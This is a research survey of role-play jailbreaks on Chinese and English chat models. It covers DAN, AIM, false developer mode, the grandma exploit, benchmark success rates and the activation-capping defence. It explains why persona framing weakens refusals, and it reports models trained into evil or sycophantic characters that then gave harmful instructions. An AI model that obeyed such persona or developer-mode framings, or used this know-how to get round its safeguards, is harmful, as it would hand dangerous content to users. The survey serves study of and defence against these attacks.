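# Role-play instruction attacks: jailbreaking Chinese and English language models with assigned personas

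## What a role-play instruction attack is and how it was first measured

A role-play instruction attack (角色扮演攻击) is a prompt that assigns a language model a character and then gives an instruction whose in-character answer would be unsafe. The character might be a criminal, an extremist or a fictional AI without rules. The attacker can write the prompt in ordinary sentences, without programming or access to the model's internals. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2023), of the Conversational AI (CoAI) group at Tsinghua University, named the method in *Safety Assessment of Chinese Large Language Models*. They included it as one of six "instruction attacks" in a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, published in April 2023. English-speaking users had already spread the same idea through prompts such as DAN ("Do Anything Now").

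### Assistants, refusals and jailbreaks

During pre-training, a chat model learns to predict what comes next in a huge collection of books, articles, code and forum threads. Good prediction requires some representation of the people in those texts. To continue a story about two rivals for a job, for example, a model has to track what each of them wants. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a pre-trained model to an author with a large cast of characters, or personas. A persona is any character, identity or manner that a model adopts, either by default or when instructed.

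To turn the predictor into an assistant, the developer formats the input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", and the model writes the Assistant's next turn. Post-training on many such dialogues then makes helpful, accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely. The result is the Assistant persona, the helpful, harmless character that a chat model plays by default. A company that builds a product on the model can adjust the character further with a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation.

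Refusals come from the same training. *Llama 2* (2023), for example, reports that Meta's annotators wrote hostile prompts that paired a risky subject (crime, hateful conduct, unqualified medical advice) with a style of attack, such as role playing. Meta specified that a good reply should deal with any immediate danger, explain the risks, and add further information where possible. This kind of training makes a refusal probable but not certain, so changing how a request is framed can make the refusal less probable again. A jailbreak is an input that exploits this to get a model to produce content its safety training should prevent.

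### The 2023 definition

In the role-play attack that Sun and colleagues describe, the attacker's prompt assigns the model a role and then gives it an instruction. The model carries out the instruction in the role's manner of speaking, and the answer may be unsafe. The researchers expect unsafe answers especially when the role belongs to a dangerous group, such as extremists or racists, and the model is "overly faithful to the given instructions". Developers train chat models both to follow instructions and to avoid harm. The attack puts these goals in conflict, because following the instruction well means failing to avoid harm.

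Under this definition, a model that plays a villain still passes if its answer is harmless, because only the content of the answer counts.

Sun and colleagues give an example in which the user asks ChatGPT to play an embittered armed extremist who wants to avenge a family tragedy, then asks for his political views. ChatGPT responds with a resentful speech against American politicians. The harm here is hateful speech, since the answer doesn't explain how to carry out an attack. Many later persona attacks seek practical instructions, so the 2023 results are weak evidence about how often a persona will extract, for example, working advice on a crime.

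The other five instruction attacks work differently:

- Goal hijacking appends a misleading order so that the model drops the original request and produces an unsafe statement.
- Prompt leaking tries to make the model reveal its system prompt.
- An unsafe instruction topic is a request whose subject is improper on its face, with no character to hide behind.
- An inquiry with unsafe opinion buries a prejudice in the premise of a question, for instance that migrants cause crime.
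- Reverse exposure seeks forbidden information under the pretext of wanting to avoid it.

These attack categories can overlap. A prompt that assigns the model a character with no rules and also includes an instruction to ignore earlier instructions is both role play and goal hijacking.

### Building and scoring the test

The benchmark covers fourteen categories. Six are the attacks, and the other eight are "typical safety scenarios" from ordinary conversation: insult, discrimination, crime, sensitive (mostly political) topics, physical harm, mental health, privacy and property, and ethics. Sun and colleagues hired crowd-workers to write the prompts by hand in Chinese. Each worker picked a category and wrote something likely to draw an unsafe answer, and the researchers paid double when it did. This is a sensible way to get difficult prompts, but they don't represent what users normally type.

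The workers produced 498 role-play prompts out of roughly 8,900. These averaged 77.2 characters, the longest of any category, followed by goal hijacking at 46.2, presumably because the writer has to describe a persona before giving the instruction. Sun and colleagues published about a quarter of all the test prompts and kept the rest private.

Each tested model answered each prompt once, using the sampling settings its developer recommended. Sun and colleagues then used InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, to judge whether each answer was safe, because ChatGPT sometimes refused to handle the material. They presented the prompt and the answer as a conversation between two people and asked whether the second person's reply was safe, rewording the question to suit each category. If InstructGPT's output contained the Chinese word for "no", they counted the answer as unsafe.

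The score for an attack category *i* is the share of its prompts that received a safe answer:

$$B_i = \frac{\sum_{p \in P_i} I(\mathrm{LLM}(p, r) = Y)}{|P_i|}$$

Here *P_i* is the set of prompts in the category, *p* is one of them and *r* is the model's answer to it. The function *I* equals 1 when the judge's label is "safe" (*Y*) and 0 otherwise. The leaderboard shows the result as a percentage. For example, if a model faces 125 role-play prompts, about a quarter of the 498, and the judge labels 110 of the answers safe, the role-play score is 110/125, or 88 percent. The remaining 12 percent is the unsafe-response rate, which for attack prompts is also called the attack success rate.

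The overall instruction-attack score is the plain average of the six category scores. If the model in this example scored 98 on each of the other five attacks, its average would be (88 + 5 × 98)/6, or 96.3, and a reader who saw only the average could not tell that about one in eight role-play prompts had worked. The score also doesn't measure usefulness, so a model that declined every request would score at or near 100.

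### What the leaderboard showed

Sun and colleagues assessed 15 models and published a snapshot of their leaderboard showing 12 of them, scored on the public prompts. Higher scores indicate safer models. The models date from the spring of 2023 or earlier, so the figures are out of date.

| Model | Ordinary scenarios | Instruction attacks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.58 | 98.09 | −0.49 |
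| ChatGLM-130B | 98.97 | 94.18 | −4.79 |
| ChatGLM-6B | 98.78 | 94.20 | −4.58 |
| MiniChat | 97.07 | 85.65 | −11.42 |
| BELLE | 89.58 | 81.54 | −8.04 |
| text-davinci-003 | 85.47 | 83.83 | −1.64 |
| text-davinci-002 | 56.91 | 63.87 | +6.96 |
| text-davinci-001 | 54.23 | 62.84 | +8.61 |
| ChatYuan | 44.30 | 55.04 | +10.74 |
| OPD | 45.05 | 49.01 | +3.96 |
| davinci | 40.11 | 46.80 | +6.69 |
| BLOOM | 36.24 | 48.88 | +12.64 |

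Sun and colleagues concluded that every model scores lower under instruction attack than in ordinary scenarios, but in their own snapshot this is true of the six safest models and not of the six weakest. Those six all scored higher under attack, BLOOM by more than 12 points.

They do not discuss the reversal. One plausible explanation is that an instruction attack needs a model that can follow instructions. A weak model may lose the thread of a long role-play prompt and write something irrelevant, which the judge lets through, while the same model easily agrees with a plain prejudiced remark. If so, the attacks could reveal extra vulnerability only once a model was both able to play along and fairly safe in normal conversation.

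The snapshot has no separate role-play column, so it doesn't show directly how much of the drop in the safer models is due to role play, but another reported result helps narrow the range. On goal hijacking, ChatGPT scored over 20 points above the second-safest model. Since no score can exceed 100, every other model must have scored below 80. ChatGLM-130B averaged 94.18 across all six attacks, so its average on the other five, including role play, must have been above 97, assuming both figures come from the same set of prompts. Most of its apparent weakness to instruction attacks was therefore weakness to goal hijacking. MiniChat's average was low enough that it could still have had a poor role-play score.

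The judge is another source of doubt, since Sun and colleagues give no error rate for it. In *All Languages Matter*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT a very similar question as judge. Annotators checked 1,400 of its verdicts and found 88.5 percent correct. If InstructGPT was about as reliable, the half-point difference between ChatGPT's two scores is too small to be meaningful. MiniChat's 11-point drop is harder to attribute to judging errors, unless the judge made many more errors on attacks than on ordinary conversation.

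### Later tests on the same foundations

Other researchers soon complained that the test was too easy. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Goal-Oriented Prompt Attack and Safety Evaluation for LLMs*, cited the very low failure rates of ChatGPT and ChatGLM-6B as a reason to write harsher prompts. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *SC-Safety*, observed that most models already scored above 95 percent on the existing Chinese tests. They reused the role-play definition almost word for word and built a test of 4,912 question pairs, each with a follow-up question. If a model answered a draft question safely, they rewrote the question and tried again until it drew an unsafe reply or they abandoned it.

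The pattern from the first leaderboard did not hold on this harder material. Six of the 13 models scored higher on instruction attacks than on traditional safety, including GPT-4, the safest model (86.70 against 84.51). The selection procedure may explain this, since it removed easy questions from both halves of the test. Together, the two benchmarks do not support a general rule that instruction attacks are harder to resist than ordinary unsafe questions. Xu and colleagues, too, report only a combined score for their attack types.

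Wang and colleagues adapted Sun's Chinese prompts for their multilingual benchmark, XSafety. They removed items tied to Chinese places and culture, kept 200 per category, and paid professional translators to translate them into nine more languages, including English. One role-play prompt told ChatGPT to play a rich heir who sneers at the poor. ChatGPT refused in English but accepted the role in Chinese and said that poor people should work harder.

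The aggregate figures are consistent with this pair of answers, which would prove little on its own. Annotators read answers to 250 prompts per language from five categories, one of them role play, and found 2.3 percent of ChatGPT's answers unsafe in English and 5.8 percent in Chinese. For Meta's LLaMA-2, the figures were 16.0 and 40.3 percent. Wang and colleagues attribute such gaps to safety training done mostly in English. If they are right, a role-play success rate measured in one language can't be assumed to hold in another, even with the same model and prompts.

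Sun and colleagues also released a much larger collection, SafetyPrompts, with 100,000 prompts. They showed GPT-3.5-turbo three handwritten examples at a time and had it write similar ones. The collection has 10,000 prompts for each of seven of the ordinary scenarios and 5,000 for each of the six attacks, including role play. Sun and colleagues held back prompts on sensitive topics. Every prompt comes with GPT-3.5-turbo's reply as a reference, though they estimate that about 1.6 percent of these replies are unsafe. The collection went online on April 19, 2023, according to the upload history of thu-coai's *Safety-Prompts* (2023), and its license permits free reuse.

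People have since used SafetyPrompts both to test models and to train them. HKU Business School's *英文语境下的人工智能大语言模型评测* (2024), an assessment of language models in English, drew most of its general attack prompts from SafetyPrompts and one other Chinese set. *A Method for Enhancing the Safety of Large Model Generation* (2025) uses SafetyPrompts as its main source of safety training data. Training on the prompts makes them less useful for testing. Wang and colleagues had picked Sun's prompts partly because developers were unlikely to have trained on them yet, which is no longer the case. *BabelSafe* (2026) still includes XSafety among the existing benchmarks in its experiments, but a high score on prompts of this family may now reflect training on near copies.

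Newer prompts still often elicit unsafe answers. On the mixture of plain and attack prompts in *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), four recent Chinese models gave unsafe answers at rates from 11.06 percent for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B to 28.43 percent for Kimi-K2.5.

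## The main kinds of persona attack and how often they succeed

The extremist in Sun and colleagues' example is a harmful character whose opinions the user asks to hear. Attackers use several other kinds of persona, which put different kinds of pressure on the model:

- An unrestricted alter ego is a second AI identity that supposedly has none of the chat model's rules. DAN is the best-known example. AIM is similar, an amoral character who complies with every request.
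- A false developer mode is a claim that the model is in a special testing state with its safety rules off. It borrows the authority of the developer.
- An intimate confidant is a close companion who shares the user's contempt for rules, so a refusal would mean letting the user down.
- A family story, often called the "grandma exploit" (奶奶漏洞), wraps the request in affection or nostalgia. The warm setting makes the request seem less risky.
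- An expert or authority has a professional reason to know the answer, which makes the request look like part of the job.
- Several characters can share a task. Each supplies a piece that may look harmless alone, and together they answer the request.
- A story within a story gives the request to a character inside another character's tale. Each layer puts more distance between the request and the real user.

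A single prompt can combine several of these, and many of the early ones did.

### DAN and the jailbreaks of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and users were sharing jailbreak prompts by December. For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts, including 1,405 jailbreak prompts, from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets, covering December 2022 to December 2023. The earliest DAN-type prompt they traced appeared on a Reddit forum on January 8, 2023, and variants reached other forums and Discord about a month later.

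Shen and colleagues grouped prompts with similar wording and found 131 families. Most were small and short-lived, but 11 had at least nine prompts each. The original DAN family relied almost entirely on the persona. Its prompts told ChatGPT to become DAN and repeated that DAN had no rules to follow. A more elaborate family, which appeared in February 2023, added a fake developer mode and orders to ignore earlier instructions. Its prompts averaged 934 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 426 for the original family. The extra length may not have helped much, since Shen and colleagues found no significant correlation between a prompt's length and its success.

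"Do Anything Now" tested five prompts from each of the 11 larger families, combining each prompt with 390 questions on subjects that OpenAI's usage policy restricted. It ran each combination five times and counted an attack as successful only if the model answered the question. Five of the prompts succeeded more than 95 percent of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for over 240 days.

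The average jailbreak prompt did less well, getting GPT-3.5 to answer 68.5 percent of the questions, compared with 41.0 percent without one. Many of the questions were about topics such as political lobbying or legal advice, which the model seldom refused. The effect was much clearer on questions about illegal activity, where the success rate rose from 5.3 to 51.7 percent.

ChatGLM-6B, the only Chinese model in the test, showed a similar pattern. It answered 59.7 percent of the questions without a jailbreak prompt, 68.1 percent with an average one and 97.3 percent with the most effective one. People had written these prompts mainly for ChatGPT, so they transferred to a model from another developer. The same model had scored about 94 on Sun and colleagues' instruction attacks, which fits the complaint that their test was too easy. However, the two tests counted different things as failures.

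When Shen and colleagues tried the same prompts on the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, average success fell from 68.5 to 10.3 percent. By then, the original DAN family of prompts had stopped spreading. The Chinese news site Huxiu's article on manipulating AI, *你忽悠AI 的样子，颇有你老板忽悠你时的风采* (2026), describes DAN and the grandma exploit (祖母漏洞) as early tricks that developers soon patched. However, both still sometimes work on recent Chinese models.

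### Success rates on recent Chinese models

*Who Judges the Judges?* (September 2026) provides the most useful current figures because it reports results for each kind of attack separately. Its benchmark, C-SafeQA, starts with 538 risky queries in Chinese, half questions and half statements. The researchers applied 21 transformations to these queries to produce 8,877 attack prompts. With reasoning switched off and no external filters, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, Kimi-K2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and MiniMax-M2.5 each answered every prompt once.

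Three AI models labeled every answer safe, unsafe or disputed. A fourth reviewed the answers on which they disagreed, and human experts checked samples, concentrating on those disagreements. The table below pools the answers from the four tested models and leaves out the few disputed ones.

| Persona attack | Unsafe answers | Answers labeled safe or unsafe | Unsafe-response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
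| AIM | 476 | 2,147 | 22.2% |
| Story within a story | 347 | 2,152 | 16.1% |
| DAN | 289 | 2,149 | 13.4% |
| Several characters | 269 | 2,125 | 12.7% |
| Expert, authority or other role | 239 | 2,133 | 11.2% |
| False developer mode | 236 | 2,150 | 11.0% |
| Grandma exploit | 231 | 2,146 | 10.8% |
| Intimate confidant | 209 | 2,151 | 9.7% |

Without any transformation, the same 538 queries drew unsafe answers between 0.93 percent (Qwen3.5) and 3.35 percent (DeepSeek-V3.2) of the time. Personas therefore raised the rate of unsafe answers severalfold, although most attempts still failed. The last four attacks in the table differ too little to support a firm ranking.

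AIM's lead comes mostly from one model. Kimi-K2.5 gave unsafe answers to 59.6 percent of the AIM prompts, or about 320 of 538, which is about two thirds of the 476 unsafe AIM answers in the table. The other three models gave the remaining 156 or so, out of about 1,600 answers, an average of about 10 percent. AIM worked on those three no more often than the confidant or the grandma exploit worked on all four models.

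Goal hijacking succeeded less often against these four models than any persona attack, with a pooled rate of 8.5 percent in C-SafeQA. Most models on Sun and colleagues' leaderboard had handled goal hijacking badly in 2023, but the prompts and models were different, so the low rate in C-SafeQA doesn't show that goal hijacking has become less effective in general.

Hiding the text of a request worked even better. One attack that conceals the sensitive content in a word puzzle drew unsafe answers 91 percent of the time, but the researchers applied it only to the 269 statements, so the figure isn't strictly comparable with those in the table. Another disguise, applied to all 538 queries, drew unsafe answers 17.6 percent of the time, more than any persona attack except AIM. Qwen3.5 and MiniMax-M2.5 resisted familiar personas fairly well but often failed on hidden text. A model may have learned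 to recognize well-known characters but not harmful requests that it has to piece together.

All these rates depend heavily on which prompts the researchers choose. *JailBench* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) began with 540 risky questions in Chinese, to which 13 models gave unsafe answers 3.2 percent of the time on average. The researchers then built up a pool of more than 1,000 jailbreak prompts of various kinds and combined the 20 most effective with the same questions, which raised the average to 59.0 percent. That figure is a reasonable estimate of what a determined attacker with good prompts could do to those models, which are now old, but it is a poor guide to how well a typical jailbreak works.

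### Chinese and English compared

ChatGPT gave more unsafe answers in Chinese than in English when Wang and colleagues tested it with translated prompts. Later studies reached different conclusions about which language is riskier, sometimes for the same model.

Ying, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models*, wrote 3,100 test cases based on China's security requirements for generative AI and ran them on DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 in Chinese and English. Averaged over the four main risk categories, R1 gave unsafe answers 22.5 percent of the time in Chinese and 62.2 percent in English, while V3 gave them 9.3 percent of the time in Chinese and 12.9 percent in English. The average gap between the languages was 21.7 percentage points, nearly all of it due to R1. One plausible explanation for R1's gap is that DeepSeek did more safety training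 on these subjects in Chinese.

These were plain requests without a persona. When Ying and colleagues added common jailbreak methods, R1's failure rates rose to roughly 80–90 percent in Chinese and 85–95 percent in English. With rates this high, the two languages could not differ much.

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *The Tower of Babel Revisited* that attacks succeeded more often in Chinese than in English, the opposite of Ying and colleagues' overall result. They translated 32 harmful questions by hand from English into Chinese and tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini-1.5-Pro and Qwen-Max with several jailbreak designs. One of the designs gives the model a setting and a character, so this study is closer to a bilingual test of persona attacks than Ying and colleagues' is. Because both studies included DeepSeek-R1, their disagreement suggests that the choice of questions and attacks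 matters at least as much as the language.

Zhao, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Strata-Sword*, show how this can happen within a single benchmark. They tested 23 models at three levels of difficulty. The first level has 100 plain harmful requests in English and their Chinese translations. The second applies the same six attack methods in both languages, including one that wraps the request in a fictional or other scenario. The third mixes shared methods with some that exist in only one language, such as attacks built on the structure of Chinese characters. The table shows attack success rates (%) for six of the models, with English first and Chinese second.

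| Model | Plain requests | Simple attacks | Complex attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4 / 3 | 5 / 24 | 41 / 64 |
| Mistral-Large | 30 / 5 | 26 / 21 | 81.5 / 52 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2 / 1 | 21 / 14 | 67.8 / 44 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 / 1 | 1 / 8 | 14.5 / 34 |
| GPT-4o | 0 / 0 | 5 / 6 | 35 / 30 |
| GPT-5-chat | 0 / 0 | 3 / 16 | 48.5 / 28 |

On plain requests, where the wording is the same apart from translation, most of these models show almost no difference between languages, but Mistral-Large was much less safe in English. Differences appear when attacks are added, though their direction varies. GPT-5-chat was less safe in Chinese on the simple attacks and less safe in English on the complex ones. The most effective complex attack, which disguises the request as computer code, appears only in the English set, so the English figures in the last column may be high because of that attack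 rather than the language.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the Llama, Vicuna and Mistral models are safer in English and the Qwen3 models in Chinese. This fits the theory that each developer trains most thoroughly in its main language, except that the results for Mistral-Large contradict it at every level. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) also found that the safest language varies by model. On plain harmful requests in ten languages, English was the safest for the open models and one of the least safe for Anthropic's Sonnet.

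For persona attacks, these studies can't separate the effect of language from the effect of the choice of prompts. Doing so would require running careful translations of the same persona prompts on the same models and reporting a success rate for each persona in each language. It would also require testing the same requests without a persona, because a model that is already less safe in Chinese may be no more vulnerable to personas in Chinese.

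### Why fewer refusals need not mean more harm

A persona can stop a model from refusing without getting anything harmful out of it. In one test in *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), persona prompts cut GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate from 98.7 to 1.3 percent, while the rate of harmful answers stayed near 5 percent. The model can stay in character and still avoid the question. For example, a pirate character asked how to break into a house might boast about past burglaries without explaining how to do one.

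A test that counts every non-refusal as a success would count the pirate's boast. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, proposed a score that also measures how useful the answer is:

$$\text{score} = (1 - r) \times \frac{s + c}{2}$$

Here *r* is 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it doesn't, while *s* and *c* rate how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 0 to 1. If the pirate's boast has an *s* of 0 and a *c* of 0.25, its total is 0.125, whereas a simple count of non-refusals would give it 1.

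Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 answers from four models by how fully each answer met the harmful request. Counting every answer without a refusal phrase as a success gave scores that averaged 0.48 higher than the human ratings on the same scale. When they tested 37 jailbreaks with their own scoring method, most produced poor answers, though a few worked very well.

Jailbreaks can make a model less capable. Souly and colleagues tested this on Dolphin, a model trained by its developers to remove its safety behavior. Because Dolphin already answers harmful requests, any change in the quality of its answers must come from the jailbreak prompt. The prompts that best overcame refusals in other models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. GPT-4o showed the same pattern on ordinary exam questions wrapped in jailbreak prompts. Quality seemed to fall most with unusual encodings,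 so a simple persona may do less damage.

Refusal rates were also a poor guide to safety in C-SafeQA. Across all prompts, Kimi-K2.5 refused 31.7 percent and DeepSeek-V3.2 only 11.9 percent, yet Kimi gave more unsafe answers (28.4 percent against 23.6). A model can refuse many requests and still handle the rest badly, or it can avoid harm without refusing, for instance by answering a risky question with a warning or a correction.

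An unsafe answer may be of little practical use to an attacker. C-SafeQA's policy covers offensive and misleading content as well as dangerous instructions, so a model can fail by faithfully translating a sentence that glamorizes smoking. The researchers therefore recorded how many unsafe answers offered help of medium or high practical value. Kimi-K2.5 failed more often than Qwen3.5, and about two thirds of its unsafe answers offered such help, compared with under 40 percent of Qwen3.5's.

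## Why an assigned character weakens refusals

Researchers have two main explanations for why persona prompts work. One is that the model's training to follow instructions conflicts with its training to avoid harm. The other is that refusing is part of the Assistant persona, so a model playing someone else is less likely to refuse. The two explanations are compatible, and some of the evidence fits both.

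### A conflict between training goals

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) gave an early statement of the first explanation in *Jailbroken*. They add that a model's original training to predict text can also conflict with safety, and they argue that DAN prompts exploit both conflicts. The dense instructions on how to play DAN draw on the model's training to follow instructions. The prompts also ask for an answer in DAN's name, and once the model has started one, a polite refusal is an unlikely continuation given the text it saw in pre-training.

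Wei and colleagues tested this idea with simpler prompts that had no character. GPT-4 answered 7 of 32 harmful requests when the prompt told it to open its answer eagerly, compared with 2 when the prompt specified a neutral greeting. It answered 8 when the prompt banned the usual wording of refusals, and none when the prompt reversed those rules. The samples are small, but the results suggest that ordinary instructions about form can compete with safety training.

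The same study tested AIM, which was also the most successful persona attack in C-SafeQA. Under AIM, GPT-3.5 answered 31 of the 32 requests, GPT-4 answered 24 and Claude v1.3 answered none. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role play, and Claude even refused a harmless request when it came with one of these personas. Claude remained vulnerable to other kinds of jailbreak.

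Conflicting goals can explain this difference, since a model's response should depend on how thoroughly the developer trained each goal. But the explanation is hard to refute, because any response can be attributed to whichever goal was stronger. Wei and colleagues couldn't examine how the companies had trained the models, so they describe their own confirmation as indirect.

### A change of character

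The second explanation builds on Marks and colleagues' view that the Assistant is one character among many. A persona prompt would then move the model away from the Assistant and toward another character and its habits.

Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023) provided early evidence in *Toxicity in ChatGPT*. They used the system prompt to assign ChatGPT 90 personas, mostly historical figures, and asked it to say something negative about countries, religions, professions and other subjects. An automatic tool scored each answer's toxicity from 0 to 1. They also estimated how often ChatGPT would respond at all to requests for something toxic.

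| Persona | Average toxicity | Chance of responding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| A good person | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| A normal person | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| A bad person | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The "bad person" result fits either explanation, because a model that was only obeying the instruction would also say nasty things. The "normal person" persona doesn't call for toxicity, yet ChatGPT was about three times as likely to respond with that persona as with none. This would make sense if some of its refusals depended on being the Assistant. But a normal person doesn't talk like a cautious AI model, so obedience could also explain part of the increase.

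Deshpande and colleagues also asked an older OpenAI model how likely each persona was to be "good" or "bad". Its estimates correlated strongly (0.7) with how toxic ChatGPT was when playing that persona. In the system prompt, the researchers told ChatGPT only to copy the person's style and word choice, so the differences in toxicity must have come largely from what ChatGPT had learned about these people.

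### The Assistant Axis

If a persona prompt moves a model away from the Assistant, the change should be visible in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each token. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) looked for this change in three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

Lu and colleagues began with 275 roles, from consultants and teachers to ghosts and pirates, and wrote five system prompts for each with the help of another AI model. They paired each prompt with the same 240 questions, giving 1,200 answers per role. An AI judge sorted the answers by how fully the model had taken on the role. For each role with enough suitable answers, they averaged the model's activations across those answers to get a "role vector", a list of numbers that represents the model playing that role. They did the same for the default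 Assistant, using the same questions with either no system prompt or one that told the model to behave normally.

The Assistant Axis is the default Assistant average minus the average of the role vectors, counting only answers in which the model fully played the role:

$$a = \bar{h}_{\text{Assistant}} - \bar{h}_{\text{roles}}$$

A model's activations contain thousands of numbers, but an example with two shows how to calculate the axis. Suppose the Assistant average is (7, 5), and two role vectors, (1, 3) and (5, 1), average to (3, 2). The axis is the difference between these averages, (4, 3). Its length is 5, so dividing by 5 gives a direction of length one, *v* = (0.8, 0.6).

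We project a state onto this direction by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. The Assistant average projects to 0.8 × 7 + 0.6 × 5 = 8.6, and the role average projects to 3.6. If a persona prompt puts the model at (2, 4), its projection is 4.0, so on this measure it is much closer to the role average than to the Assistant average.

To check that the Assistant Axis was not arbitrary, Lu and colleagues also looked for the direction along which the role vectors varied most. In all three models, this direction was similar to the Assistant Axis. Roles such as evaluator and consultant were toward one end, with the default Assistant near the extreme, and characters such as bards and ghosts were toward the other.

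Part of this structure seems to come from pre-training. Lu and colleagues took two models that had been pre-trained but not trained as chat assistants, and pushed them toward the Assistant end. The models then more often completed sentences about their purpose the way a therapist, consultant or other helpful person would. This supports the idea that post-training builds the Assistant out of characters learned in pre-training.

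### Steering a model along the axis

Lu and colleagues tested whether the pattern in the activations influences refusals or is only a side effect of role play. They steered the models by adding a multiple of the axis to the activations while the models wrote. In the two-number example, steering two units toward the Assistant adds (1.6, 1.2) and moves the state from (2, 4) to (3.6, 5.2), which has a projection of 6.

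They tried steering three models toward and away from the Assistant on 1,100 combinations of a harmful persona and a question, covering 44 categories of harm. Without steering, 65.3 to 88.5 percent of the answers were harmful, depending on the model. The questions without a persona drew harmful answers only 0.5 to 4.5 percent of the time. Steering toward the Assistant significantly reduced the harmful answers in all three models, while steering away increased them slightly. When steered toward the Assistant, the models tended to address the topic in a harmless way rather than refuse outright, for instance by suggesting a boycott where the unsteered model had suggested sabotage.

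Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, found a similar effect when they combined AIM with 315 harmful requests in each of nine languages. Steering Qwen3-32B toward the Assistant cut the share of responses that gave clear, useful help with the request from 51.1 to 22.9 percent, and steering it away raised the share to 57.7 percent.

These experiments are good evidence that position along the axis affects whether persona jailbreaks succeed, but it isn't the only influence. In another test, Lu and colleagues assigned a role in the first turn of a conversation and made a harmful request in the second. The further the first answer was from the Assistant end, the more often the model complied, but the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52). An angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful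 answers. Leaving the Assistant persona seems to make harmful answers possible, and the new character then affects how likely they are.

### Activation capping

Constant steering changes every answer, including harmless ones, and can make a model less capable. Lu and colleagues therefore designed a more selective method, activation capping, which acts only when the model has moved too far from the Assistant:

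$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau, 0)$$

*h* is the model's current state at one layer, *v* is the axis (with length one, as in the example), ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the projection and τ is the threshold. If the projection is above τ, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If it is below τ, the rule raises it to τ. Despite its name, the "cap" is therefore a lower limit on how Assistant-like the state can be.

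With τ = 8 in the earlier example, the rule leaves the Assistant average unchanged because its projection, 8.6, is already above τ. The persona state (2, 4) has a projection of 4, so the rule adds 4 × (0.8, 0.6) and moves it to (5.2, 6.4), which has a projection of 8. The rule doesn't change the part of the state at right angles to the axis, so the model can keep other information, such as the topic of the conversation.

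Lu and colleagues report capping results for Qwen and Llama, where they had to cap several neighboring layers at once (8 of Qwen's 64 and 16 of Llama's 80). They set the threshold at the 25th percentile of the projections in their data.

The best settings reduced harmful answers to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60 percent without lowering overall performance on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic, whose fellowship program supported the research, reports a reduction of roughly 50 percent in its summary.

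Even at the higher figure, a 60 percent reduction, a persona jailbreak that works 65 to 88 percent of the time would still work about 26 to 35 percent of the time. Lu and colleagues also chose the settings by comparing results on these same kinds of test, so the benefit could be smaller on new attacks.

### How far one axis can explain persona attacks

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a single straight line probably doesn't capture everything that makes up the Assistant. The three models they tested were well short of the frontier, and none reasoned before answering. The method requires access to a model's activations, so outside researchers can't repeat it on closed models such as GPT or Claude. Those models may work similarly, but these experiments don't show that they do.

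The axis also varies by language, which matters for comparing attacks in Chinese and English. Yoo and colleagues extracted it separately in 31 languages from Qwen3-32B and measured the cosine similarity between the directions, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Two separate extractions in English scored 0.97, while Chinese and English scored only 0.62, the lowest match with English of any language common on the web.

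The default Assistant and the role-playing states were also further apart in Chinese than in any other language. Yoo and colleagues suggest that Qwen's Chinese Assistant may have acquired an extra element of rule-following through training on politically sensitive topics. They couldn't check this without the training data, and they relied on machine translations that no person had reviewed.

These differences matter for capping because, in every language except English, the model's ordinary Assistant state fell below the threshold set for English. An English cap would therefore alter normal answers in Chinese as well as jailbroken ones. Steering with the English axis transferred fairly well to other languages. When Yoo and colleagues steered the model away from the Assistant, using a language's own axis instead of the English one raised the rate of harmful help by only about 2 percentage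 points.

Role play may also overlap with a more general ability to tell stories. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar axis as a measuring scale, "not as a canonical or unique" direction for the Assistant. In its experiments, strengthening or weakening internal features linked to narrative moved the model's state along the scale, even for features that were barely active in the Assistant's ordinary answers. If the same mechanism separates the Assistant from both characters and stories, that would help explain why fictional framing can work without a detailed persona.

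### Comparing the two explanations

Testing whether a model can keep an assigned role and still avoid harm helps tell the explanations apart. In one of Lu and colleagues' case studies, a prompt told Qwen to play a broker who deals in insider information. Without capping, Qwen gave unethical advice. With capping, it still accepted the role but refused the harmful requests or suggested legal alternatives. The cap therefore did more than make Qwen ignore the persona instruction. This favors a change of character as the explanation, though the evidence is a single conversation.

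Training a character into a model can also weaken its refusals. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, trained two open models on answers to everyday questions written in the manner of an evil, a sycophantic or a fabricating assistant. Prompts that matched these characters extracted usable harmful instructions at most 1 percent of the time from the original models and 45 to 81 percent of the time after the training.

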